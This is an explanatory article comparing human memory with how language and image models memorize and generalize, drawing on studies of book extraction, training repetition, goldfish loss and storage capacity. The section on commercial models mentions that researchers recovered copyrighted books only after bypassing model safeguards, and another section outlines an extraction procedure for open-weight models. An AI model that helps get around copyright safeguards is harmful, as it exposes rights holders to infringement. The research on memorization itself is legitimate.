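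Two further tests agree with this account. If the early memory acts like a loose description, it should leave as much of the picture to the random starting noise as a caption does. Saglietti and colleagues compared each picture made with the early vectors to fifty made with the caption that had originally produced the target. In about 20% of cases, the closest caption picture was the one that had started from the same noise, against 2% by chance. Exact copying should require control over particular places in the image, and the vectors' influence did become more tied to position late in training. Saglietti and colleagues do not claim to have established the mechanism, because their mathematical model greatly simplifies what happens inside Stable Diffusion.

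The explanation also implies that the general stage depends on what the model already knows. To test this, the researchers tried four examples each of six types of very unusual image. With inkblots, the memory went directly from "an inkblot" to the specific inkblot. It failed to store images in which every other square was solid red, and tended to recover the underlying picture without the squares. Abstract patterns and photographs cut into shuffled patches did go through a general stage, in which the colours and rough layout came first. The effect therefore weakens or disappears for some unfamiliar images, but not for all of them.

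### What the exact copies could no longer do

As the memories became more exact, they became less useful for anything except reproducing the target. Saglietti and colleagues trained thirty memories on one portrait each and tested them with 300 new pictures of the same people in other poses and settings. The program matched each picture to whichever memory best helped the network remove noise from it. It identified 77% of the pictures correctly after 25 training steps but only 12% after 5,000, compared with 3.3% expected from guessing. After 5,000 steps, it matched 199 of the 300 pictures to the same memory.

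The late memories were also harder to edit. The researchers took an edited version of a portrait, such as one with a new expression or background, partly covered it with noise and had the model restore it. With early memories, the results mostly kept the edit. By the end of training, 93% of the results reverted to the original portrait. Search by description declined less. A detailed caption still retrieved the right memory 63% of the time, down from between 80% and 87%. Saglietti and colleagues acknowledge that a different way of training the vectors might avoid some of these losses.

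Psychologists have made a similar case for imprecise memory in people. Denis and colleagues note that a memory that has lost detail can be more flexible and easier to apply to new situations, although the loss is a problem in eyewitness testimony.

### Rehearsal and forgetting

This experiment is among the strongest support for comparing models with human memory, because nobody designed the program to learn content first. Spens and Burgess, by contrast, designed their fast store to keep a gist and a few surprising details. However, Stable Diffusion originally learned from images with captions, so human language may have helped determine which features it treats as broad.

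But with more training, the network's memory moved towards an exact copy, while human memory loses wording as time passes. The experiment resembles rehearsal more than forgetting, because training steps are more like repeated study than the passing of time. An actor learning a speech also knows roughly what it says before he knows it word for word.

To study forgetting, researchers could train the same vectors on other images and check whether the first image lost its surface detail before its content. Spens and Burgess did something close to this with stories. As they fine-tuned Mistral on new stories, its versions of the old ones became less concrete and less detailed, as people's do. But the gist did not always outlast the details. The point of Jane's story was that she arrived late, yet early in this process Mistral's version already focused on a promotion she had worked hard for, and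 later it had her saving up for a house.

The main image experiment also did not train the diffusion model's weights. The eight vectors are an extra input, so they are more like a very precise caption than anything the model learned in pretraining. In a supplementary test, Saglietti and colleagues trained a small correction to the weights on one image and again found that general content was learned first. This makes it more plausible that ordinary training follows the same order, but in pretraining the weights have to learn a huge number of items together, rather than a single image.

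The result is relevant to OpenAI's comparison of its model to a well-read teacher, who remembers the gist of a text while forgetting its wording. If a model has learned only the gist of a text, further training on that text may bring it closer to the wording.

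## Whole books: what readers and models can reproduce

People can lose the exact wording of a sentence within a minute of hearing it. A psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, played 24 recorded passages to 96 people for a dissertation study published in 1967. After each passage, they heard one more sentence and had to say whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage. Some test sentences changed the meaning of the original, while others changed only its form, for example from active to passive. When the test came straight after the original sentence, people noticed both kinds of change. After another 80 syllables of the passage, they still noticed changes of meaning but did little better than chance on changes of form.

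A more sensitive test detects longer-lasting traces of wording. In *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, Kuhbandner (2020) gave 41 students a 32-page, 3,772-word chapter of a popular science book and asked them to judge how well it taught its subject. None of them expected a memory test. They then saw two versions of a page that differed in a single unimportant word, such as two German words for "current", and had to choose the version they had read. Some students had read one version and some the other, so a preference for one word could not explain a good score. They did this for half of the pages immediately and for all of them a week later.

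On a choice between two words, people are right half the time by luck. Kuhbandner corrected for this with the formula

words remembered (%) = 2 × correct choices (%) − 100.

A student who remembers 20 words in 100 and guesses the other 80 will get about 60 right, and the formula converts that 60 back to 20. The students' corrected score was 20.9% straight after reading, which means they chose correctly about 60% of the time. A week later the score was 7.3%, or about 54% correct. The later score was significantly above chance only when Kuhbandner pooled all the pages, and the students felt they were guessing on 94% of the choices. Kuhbandner also reports that memories people were unaware of did not fade over the week. That claim is less secure, because the two tests covered different pages and the margins of error are wide.

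The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, since 60% correct on a choice between two words is not far from the 50% expected by chance. Kuhbandner's test can also detect memories that the older one would miss. Someone who doesn't feel they have seen a word may still pick it over another, but would probably call it new if it appeared alone.

Some readers remember the form of a text better than others, and some texts are easier to remember. Bordag, Opitz and Berulava (2025), in *Asymmetry in the retention of content and surface linguistic information during reading*, tracked the eye movements of 64 native and 64 non-native readers of German. Non-native readers looked longer at sentences whose grammatical form had changed since they first read them, which suggests they remembered the form. Native readers remembered the content better. Kim, Van Lancker Sidtis and Sidtis (2021), in *Emotional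 Nuance Enhances Verbatim Retention of Written Materials*, found that 15 readers recognized excerpts from emotional stories better than excerpts from neutral ones. But the excerpts they had to reject came from stories they had never read, so they could have rejected many by subject matter alone.

### Recognizing a word and reciting a page

Recognition is a far easier test than recitation. Kuhbandner's students saw the rest of the page and had only two words to choose from, but to recite the page they would have had to produce every word themselves. Even when choosing between two words, someone who was right 60% of the time would get twenty in a row right only about once in 27,000 attempts (0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.00004). The Harvard students, who had no words to choose from, could write out very little of "The War of the Ghosts" exactly.

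A few people do much better after one reading. Kim Peek, a man famous for his memory, read a 656-page thriller in 85 minutes and four months later quoted several passages verbatim, according to researchers Kuhbandner cites. Most people who recite long texts have rehearsed them. Actors learn whole parts, and many Muslims learn the entire Qur'an, about 77,000 words of Arabic, usually through years of daily recitation to a teacher who corrects their mistakes. With enough practice, then, people with ordinary memories can learn a whole book word for word.

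### How to look for a book in a model's weights

Asking a chatbot to recite a book is a poor test of what its weights contain, because its developer may have trained it to refuse. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) instead studies 14 models that anyone can download and run. Researchers can see the probability that such a model assigns to every possible next token.

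1. Take 100 tokens from the start of the book and use the first 50 as the prompt.
2. Run the whole passage through the model once. For each of the last 50 tokens, note the probability that the model gives it when all the earlier tokens are correct.
3. Multiply these 50 probabilities: *p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀. The result is the chance that the model, given the prompt, would produce the next 50 tokens exactly.
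4. Count the passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, which means about one success in a thousand attempts.
5. Move ten characters forward and repeat, to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages.

A product of fifty probabilities can be very small even when each one is high. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting all fifty right would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With 0.99 per token it would be about 61%, and with 0.5 less than one in a thousand trillion. To reach the 0.1% threshold, a model needs an average of about 0.87 per token, which is hard to achieve by guessing how a novel might continue.

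To check that a model could not pass the test by guessing well, Cooper and colleagues tried it on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to passing. In one novel, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had roughly a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

A low score is weaker evidence, because a longer prompt may extract text that a short one does not. The researchers extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, using 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% using 800-token prompts.

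### Most books and one Harry Potter book

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others used to train models. They picked half at random and chose the rest deliberately, including famous books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

By this measure, most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6% on random passages from the whole collection. But it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, and 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was in passages that met the threshold.

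The results below compare that book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the lawsuit. Each figure is the share of the book in passages that the model has at least the stated chance of reproducing exactly. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | 1% chance or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
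| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

These figures show that the pieces of the book are in the weights, but because the prompts keep supplying real text, they don't show that anyone could get the whole book out in order. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter and then fed its own output back to it. Their program searched for the most probable continuation, and when the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter, the program inserted the next chapter heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.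 Most of the differences were in formatting. The book is about as long as the Qur'an, so this resembles a person reciting the Qur'an from memory. Cooper and colleagues describe this result as an extreme case, not representative of most of the books they tested.

### Commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. For the same Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most attempts on books still in copyright recovered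 10% or less.

The four percentages can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run, the settings differed between models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers had bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but its weights may still contain the second, and a more intensive procedure did recover more text. The researchers tried only 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, so the results can't show how common such cases are. Cost also limited the experiments, with the Harry Potter run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet costing about $120. These figures may not apply to the newer models the companies have since released.

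GPT-4.1 also produced something closer to human recall. When it continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote its own version of the scene, with the same characters and much the same events, and none of its text counted as a near-exact copy. In people, psychologists call this kind of recall gist memory. Ahmed and colleagues looked closely at only a few such examples, so they do not claim that it is typical.

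### Why some wording sticks

Llama 3.1 70B trained on both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, so presence in the training data does not explain why it memorized only one of them. Repetition is the most likely explanation, and Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested its effect in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights from scratch on about 83 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages. They mixed in excerpts from old books, repeating each a fixed number of times between 1 and 128, with 500 excerpts at each level of repetition.

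They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. No model reproduced more than 50 tokens exactly from an excerpt it had been trained on fewer than eight times. After eight exposures, the largest model could continue two of the 500 excerpts for 50 tokens. After 128 exposures, it continued 248 of them for 8,000 tokens without a mistake. The mid-sized model did this for three excerpts and the smallest for none, so both repetition and size made a large difference.

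Recall also dropped sharply when Xu and colleagues took the prompt from even slightly later in the excerpt, much as someone who knows a song may have to start from the first line. In another experiment, they placed the repeated text after 4,000 tokens of unrelated text during training. Even after 128 exposures, the models' continuations were no closer to the original than unrelated text would be. The largest model had still learned a lot about these excerpts. Its typical probability for the correct next token rose from about 1% after one exposure to about 28% after 128, though that is far too low for exact recitation.

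Outside such experiments, researchers rarely know how often a text appeared in a model's training data, but its popularity gives a rough idea. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) compared how closely a version of Llama 3.1 reproduced 32 public-domain books with how many ratings each book had on the website Goodreads. The correlation was 0.5, probably because popular books have more copies and quotations online. The model reproduced *The Communist Manifesto* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* most closely. Cooper and colleagues found a similar pattern within *Beloved*, where the parts that models from several companies had memorized included famous quotations that appear on many web pages.

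It is less clear whether a model can ever memorize a passage from a single exposure. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found that 94% of the sequences a model with 6.9 billion weights had memorized recurred at least once in every five million training examples. The other 6% were rarer, but did not necessarily appear only once.

Model size does not fully explain memorization either. Cooper and colleagues extracted 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% and 5.8% from similarly sized models by DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those two models may not have been trained on the whole book. But newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size, even though Meta trained all of them on Books3.

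### Learning facts without the wording

A model's training text may state the same fact in many wordings, so the model could learn the fact without being able to recite any of its sources. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *FICTIONALQA* using invented events, which no model could know from its earlier training. They had GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about each event. They then trained several models further on a mixture of 5% these documents and 95% ordinary web text, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

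The models' scores rose within the first few passes through the documents, well before even the strongest models had memorized all of them. In the same period, the models got better at predicting documents about these events that they had not been trained on. With further training, their exact recall of the training documents improved, but they got worse at predicting the unseen ones. The eight vectors in the image experiment went through similar stages.

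Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained models on structured lists of the facts. These models learned to predict the lists almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. A student who has learned a list of dates by rote may have the same trouble in an exam. But there were far fewer lists than documents, so the models saw each list more often, which may account for part of the difference. Scores also rose on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training entirely, so some of the improvement must have come from learning what these invented stories were generally like rather than from learning particular facts.

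Developers can also change training to make exact recall less likely. Hans, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2024) proposed goldfish loss in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* Ordinary training computes the loss on every token, but goldfish loss skips some. A fixed rule based on the preceding tokens determines which ones, so training skips the same tokens each time a passage recurs. The model still receives each skipped token as context for later tokens, but it is never directly trained to predict the skipped token at that point.

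The chance of reproducing a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a few skipped tokens can lower it greatly. Suppose a model gives 49 tokens of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the one skipped token only 0.05. The chance of reproducing all 50 is about 3%, compared with about 61% if the skipped token also had a probability of 0.99.

*Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, whose developers used this method throughout pretraining. They repeated book excerpts between 1 and 128 times in the training data, then compared the models' 500-token continuations with the originals. They measured the largest share of the original's tokens that also appeared in the continuation in the same order, with gaps allowed. The larger model scored 0.188 on excerpts that appeared 128 times in its training data and 0.178 on excerpts that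 never appeared there. On the same measure, the 8-billion-weight model that Xu and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 0.965 after 128 exposures.

Goldfish loss may not explain the whole difference. The Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 180 times as many, so the repetitions made up a much smaller part of their training. But Hans and colleagues report that goldfish loss prevented memorization in their own experiments, including one that repeated a small set of texts many times.

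A model can still memorize some texts when training skips some of their tokens. Of the 10,672 excerpts that the Apertus developers tested, 22 scored 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many slightly different copies of these works. An extra line break is enough to change which tokens are skipped, so the model may learn a token from one copy that was skipped in another.

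### Two slogans

According to Cooper and colleagues, AI companies in the copyright lawsuits tend to say that their models contain only "statistical correlations", while authors describe the models as giant copying machines.

The companies' claim that models only learn patterns is wrong if a pattern means something more general than a particular text. No amount of general knowledge about English or boarding-school stories would let a model reproduce a 304-page novel almost word for word. A company could correctly reply that a memorized book is a very specific pattern in the weights, but then the claim would no longer rule out copying, which was its purpose.

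A copying machine reproduces any page put into it, but researchers could extract less than 1% of *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B, which had trained on the book. They may have missed some memorized text, but longer prompts would have to reveal a great deal more of the book before the comparison fit. The comparison also leaves out that the models in the experiment with invented events could answer questions about documents they could not yet recite. It fits Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter* much better, though how the law should treat that case is a separate question.

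### Would equal exposure make the comparison fair?

Kuhbandner's students read their chapter once, whereas Llama 3.1 70B was probably trained on the text of *Harry Potter* many times, in full copies, excerpts and quotations. It might seem fairer to compare people and models after the same number of exposures.

After one exposure, neither an ordinary reader nor the models that Xu and colleagues trained can recite a page, so the difference in recitation largely disappears. But the models were not tested on Kuhbandner's easier task. To do that, researchers could train two copies of a model once on the same chapter, using one version of the tested words for the first model and another for the second, and check whether each model gave a higher probability to the version it was trained on. A model that could not recite the chapter might still score above chance, as the students did.

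After 128 exposures, it is harder to say what treating readers and models equally would mean. A model in training gets a correction after every token, whereas someone reading a novel gets none but can stop, reread a sentence and think about it the next day. Reciting the Qur'an to a teacher resembles training more than reading does, because the learner has to produce the words and then hears what was wrong. The spacing also differs, since Xu's models processed hundreds of millions of other tokens, on average, between exposures when the 128 repetitions were spread over their training.

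There is also no single model result to compare with people, and people themselves differ, as Kim Peek shows. After the same 128 exposures, Xu's largest model reproduced long passages from about half of the excerpts, the smallest did so for almost none, and the Apertus models usually did no better than on texts they had not been trained on.

Matching the number of exposures would therefore help researchers find out how much repetition different learners need, but not what a particular model has retained. A publisher who wants to know whether a model can recite one of its novels has to test the model on that novel, even if the model had a hundred more chances to learn it than any reader.

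## Random strings: how much a model stores and when it generalizes

Testing a model on one novel can show that it stored that novel, but not how much it can store in total. Ordinary text is poorly suited to measuring this because a model can predict some of it from general knowledge of the language. If a model completes "2 to the power of 100 is" with the right 31 digits, it may have memorized them or calculated them. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training language models on random strings, which contain no pattern that could help predict the next token.

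### Bits per weight

Each string was 64 tokens long, and every token was a random choice from 2,048 possibilities. Specifying one token takes log₂(2,048) = 11 bits, so specifying a string takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Suppose that after training, the model gives the correct tokens such high probabilities that 204 bits are enough to specify the string with the model's help. The other 500 bits must be in the weights, because they could not have come from anywhere else.

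Morris and colleagues added up these savings over whole datasets. The models stored small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total reached a ceiling, so the models stored less about each string as the number of strings grew. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings. The ceiling rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount stored per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used to store the strings.

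These measurements come from models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, so any capacity figure for a larger model is an extrapolation. Morris and colleagues also used their estimate to predict how reliably someone could tell whether a model had trained on a given text, and the predictions were fairly accurate for models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

Other experiments give lower figures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and estimated that they stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could learn a whole set of random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, these models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight. The minimum size also depended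 heavily on how carefully the researchers tuned the training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates at 2 to 4 bits, but Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 in their small models. The figure of 3.6 is therefore specific to one kind of model, data and training.

### Separating memorization from generalization

With real text, some of what a model has learned about a passage is general knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues separate the two by comparing the trained model with a reference model, which stands for that general knowledge. If B(*x* | *M*) is the number of bits needed to specify a text *x* with the help of *M*, then

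unintended memorization of *x* = B(*x* | reference) − B(*x* | reference and trained model).

Unintended memorization is the information about a particular text that the trained model adds to what the reference model already provides. The rest of what the trained model contributes counts as generalization. In practice, unintended memorization is the number of bits needed to encode the text with the reference model, minus the number needed with whichever of the two models gives the text a higher probability. If a sentence takes 60 bits with the reference model and 45 with the trained one, the unintended memorization is 15 bits. If the trained model would need 70, it is zero. A reference model that can work out 2 to the power of 100 needs almost no bits for the answer, so a trained model that also gets it right has little or no unintended memorization of it.

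The result depends on the choice of reference. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a model trained on a larger collection that included the same texts. If both models had memorized a famous quotation, the formula would count it as generalization.

### When the text outgrows the model

Morris and colleagues then trained models on 64-token pieces of web text, after removing duplicates. As long as the text fitted within a model's capacity, more text led to more unintended memorization. Just before the text exceeded that capacity, the model's predictions on unseen text got worse. Once the text exceeded it, those predictions improved, a pattern called double descent, and unintended memorization fell. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to use the same information for many texts, and that this produces generalization.

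The researchers also gave the models the first 32 tokens of each piece of text and checked whether the models could complete it. Models trained on very little text completed every piece, but those trained on a great deal completed pieces from their training data barely more often than unseen ones, so nearly all of their successes came from generalizing.

Some texts were exceptions. In a 20-million-weight model trained past its capacity on mostly English text, the pieces with the rarest words tended to be the most memorized. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized pieces contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

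### Why an average says little about one book

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

That capacity, divided among 15 trillion tokens, is about 0.002 bits per token. If a good model needs about 3 bits to specify a token of ordinary prose, the weights have room for less than a thousandth of the training text. The model could still contain a copy of a particular book.

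But a book is tiny compared with a large model. At an assumed 3 bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens takes up 300,000 bits. A model with 70 billion weights could hold about 252 billion bits, so the book would fill roughly a millionth of its capacity, and a thousand such books would fill about 0.1%. Even at Song and Ye's much lower figure for capacity, one book would need only about five millionths. The average therefore rules out storing everything, but it doesn't show whether a model has stored any particular book. It is compatible with Llama 3.1 70B having memorized nearly all of one Harry Potter novel and very little of most other books.

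### Generalizing with room to spare

Morris and colleagues write that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity is full. Grokking usually means that a model gets its training examples right long before it gets new ones right. Song and Ye tested whether full capacity explains grokking by training models on division modulo a prime number. In arithmetic modulo 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They used larger primes, trained models on half of the possible divisions and tested them on the other half. For the prime 113, the training half has 6,328 divisions, and storing the answers without finding a rule would take about 43,000 bits.

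Song and Ye found that models generalized immediately even when they had somewhat more room than they needed to store the answers, so a lack of room can't have forced them to find the rule. Only considerably larger models memorized the training half first and generalized later.

Their explanation is a race between two processes. To time memorization by itself, they trained models on random answers and found that it took about

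12.07 × e^(11.1*f*)

passes through the data, where *f* is the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. A model that the data would half fill needs about 3,100 passes, while one that the data would fill to a tenth needs about 37. Larger models also generalize faster, but the time they need to memorize falls more steeply, so beyond a certain size memorization wins. The size at which the two times crossed was correlated with the size at which grokking began, though it did not match it exactly. Song and Ye's formulas also predicted that for primes above about 168, no model of any size would consistently memorize first. At 197 and 199, no size they tried did so in all ten runs.

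These models were very small and learned exact arithmetic, where a simple rule covers every case. Most text has no such rule. But the experiment shows that a model can generalize even when it has room to memorize, so a shortage of storage is not the only cause of generalization.

### Cases that occur only once

Memorizing can also be the best way to get new cases right. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts from the fact that many datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of case and a great many rare ones. Suppose a program learns to sort 50,000 animal photos into groups such as birds and mammals. Exactly one photo shows a kakapo, a flightless green parrot that looks more like a mammal to the program. If about one in 50,000 future photos will show a kakapo, memorizing that the kakapo is a bird will help the program classify them. If the photo is an outlier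 that will never recur, memorizing it brings almost no benefit.

The program can't tell from a single photo which is true. If it ignores all such cases, it will get the useful ones wrong, and a long-tailed collection has enough of those to matter. The best policy is to memorize one-off cases in general, including some that turn out to be useless or mislabelled. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples, and a kind's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

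Feldman's definition of memorization is different from the one used for books. He measures how much an example changes the answer to itself:

mem(*x*) = P(correct on *x* after training with *x*) − P(correct on *x* after training without *x*).

If the program calls the kakapo a bird 95% of the time when it has trained on the photo and 10% of the time when it has not, the score is 0.85. The program has to remember the answer to get that score, but it doesn't have to be able to reproduce the photo. His argument therefore gives no reason for a language model to store a novel word for word. He also assumes that the learner can't work out the rare case from the others. A person who noticed the kakapo's beak and feathers would not need to memorize that it is a bird.

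Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the photos, and compared the networks that had seen a given photo with those that had not. About 32% of the photos had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these photos from training lowered accuracy on new photos by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. They also found 1,462 test photos, 2.9% of the total, that depended noticeably on particular memorized training photos. Of these, 1,298 depended on a single training photo, which usually looked similar to the test photo.

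This is good evidence that memorizing rare examples helps, but the overall gain was modest. Memorization mattered much less in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the mathematical proofs apply to typical datasets. Feldman also points to training methods that protect privacy by keeping a network from memorizing any individual example. In one comparison on photos of house numbers, such a method reached 82.7% accuracy, while ordinary training of the same model reached 92.8%.

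### How much people store

Estimates of how much people store vary far more than those for models. The number of synapses in the cortex suggests an upper limit of about 10¹³ bits, but nobody knows how many of them contribute to memory or how much they duplicate one another. In the 1980s, the psychologist Thomas Landauer based his estimates on people's performance instead. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes his methods. In one, he assumed that memory stores each picture under a random code, and that people make a mistake when two pictures share a code. He calculated that codes of 10 to 14 bits per picture would produce the number of mistakes people actually make. His methods all gave a total of around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* reports his estimate of the rate at which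 people learn as about two bits per second.

*Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) criticized Landauer's figure in the same journal. Landauer gave the figure's main limit in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Morris and colleagues could measure a model's capacity by adding strings until it stored no more, but nobody has done the same with a person's memory.

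In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) tested how much detail people remember by showing 14 people pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. The participants then saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they had seen before. They were right 92.5% of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or position. Brady's tests required people to remember detail. In an older experiment with 10,000 scenes, people were right 83% of the time, but *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out that the wrong answers were so unlike the right ones that remembering the gist might have been enough.

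Brady and colleagues used an extension of Landauer's method to calculate that people needed at least 17.8 bits per picture. For all 2,500 pictures, that comes to 44,500 bits, which is less than six kilobytes and smaller than most photo files. But these bits measure only the length of the codes needed to keep the pictures apart. They note that the method would give the same answer for people who remembered 80% of 100 landscapes as for people who remembered 80% of 100 coloured letters. They say a true estimate would require knowing how the brain encodes what it sees.

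Estimates of how much people can remember also depend on the test. The review *Keeping it real* cites studies in which other kinds of test indicated a smaller capacity for pictures, though what people did remember was no less detailed. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* describes research into whether this memory is really visual or depends on what the objects mean to people.

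| Estimate | Bits | What the bits measure |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the human cortex | 10¹³ | A physical upper limit |
| Model with 8 billion weights, at 3.6 bits each | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | Storage of random strings, extrapolated from small models |
| Landauer | 10⁹ | What people appear to remember |
| Mollica and Piantadosi | 1.25 × 10⁷ | An adult's knowledge of English, mostly word meanings |
| Brady and colleagues | 4.5 × 10⁴ | Codes that distinguish 2,500 pictures |

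The 8-billion-weight model could hold about 29 times Landauer's estimate for a person, but about 1/350 of the estimate based on synapses. We can't tell from these figures whether people or models store more.

### Do people generalize because they forget?

Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious" is about a man who forgets nothing and so has trouble with general ideas. It bothers him that a dog seen from the side has the same name when seen from the front a minute later. The story illustrates the popular idea that people generalize because they forget, which is often contrasted with the idea that models memorize instead of understanding.

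Some evidence supports the first half. Losing detail can make people's memories more flexible, and as the vectors in the image experiment became more exact, they became less useful for new pictures. But Morris and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, which generalized better when they had too much text to memorize. If losing detail helps people generalize, it seems to help models too, so it does not distinguish people from models.

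Forgetting is not necessary either, since Brady's participants remembered details of thousands of objects and could still tell what kind of thing each one was. Brady and colleagues connect this with exemplar models, theories in which people classify a new object by comparing it with stored examples. Their results show that human memory is large enough for such theories but don't establish that the theories are right. They also mention that keeping the details may help because a person need not decide in advance which ones will matter. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests a related benefit for neural networks, where memorizing rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of their features.

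Basareh and colleagues found that models can memorize and generalize at the same time, although the second half of the contrast treats these as alternatives. In some of their datasets, a third of the facts followed from the others, as "Ann is Carl's grandmother" follows from "Ann is Bea's mother" and "Bea is Carl's parent". For all but the smallest datasets, models too small to store as many random facts could recall every fact, so they must have used the connections. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned the training less thoroughly. A model that fails to use a pattern may therefore have been poorly trained rather than generally unable to find patterns.

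Some apparent memorization is closer to good guessing, so counting every exact completion as memorization exaggerates how much a model has memorized. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, studied passages that Pythia models could complete exactly for 32 tokens. They trained a second network to sort the passages by which earlier tokens the model used for each prediction. The clearest division was between passages whose opening largely determined the rest, for example because the text was repetitive, and passages that the model recalled because it had trained on many copies.

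Counting only exact completions can also miss some memorization. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening lines of functions (small units of a program) from their training data. They chose functions with distinctive logic, such as a company's own business rules. An AI agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten different inputs. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, the model's version was worded differently but gave matching results on at least 80% of the inputs, while a similar model without the same training on that code failed to match the original. The comparison models were mostly earlier versions of the same models, so the later models' greater general skill may explain some of the difference. Even so, a model that puts something in its own words has not necessarily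 worked it out for itself, and the same is true of a student who paraphrases a textbook.

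## Two rules in sequence: when new learning damages old

What a learner remembers also depends on what it learns next. In an experiment published in 1959, Barnes and Underwood taught people to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. Learning the second list made people gradually forget the first, an effect psychologists call interference. But even after they had stopped improving on the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first.

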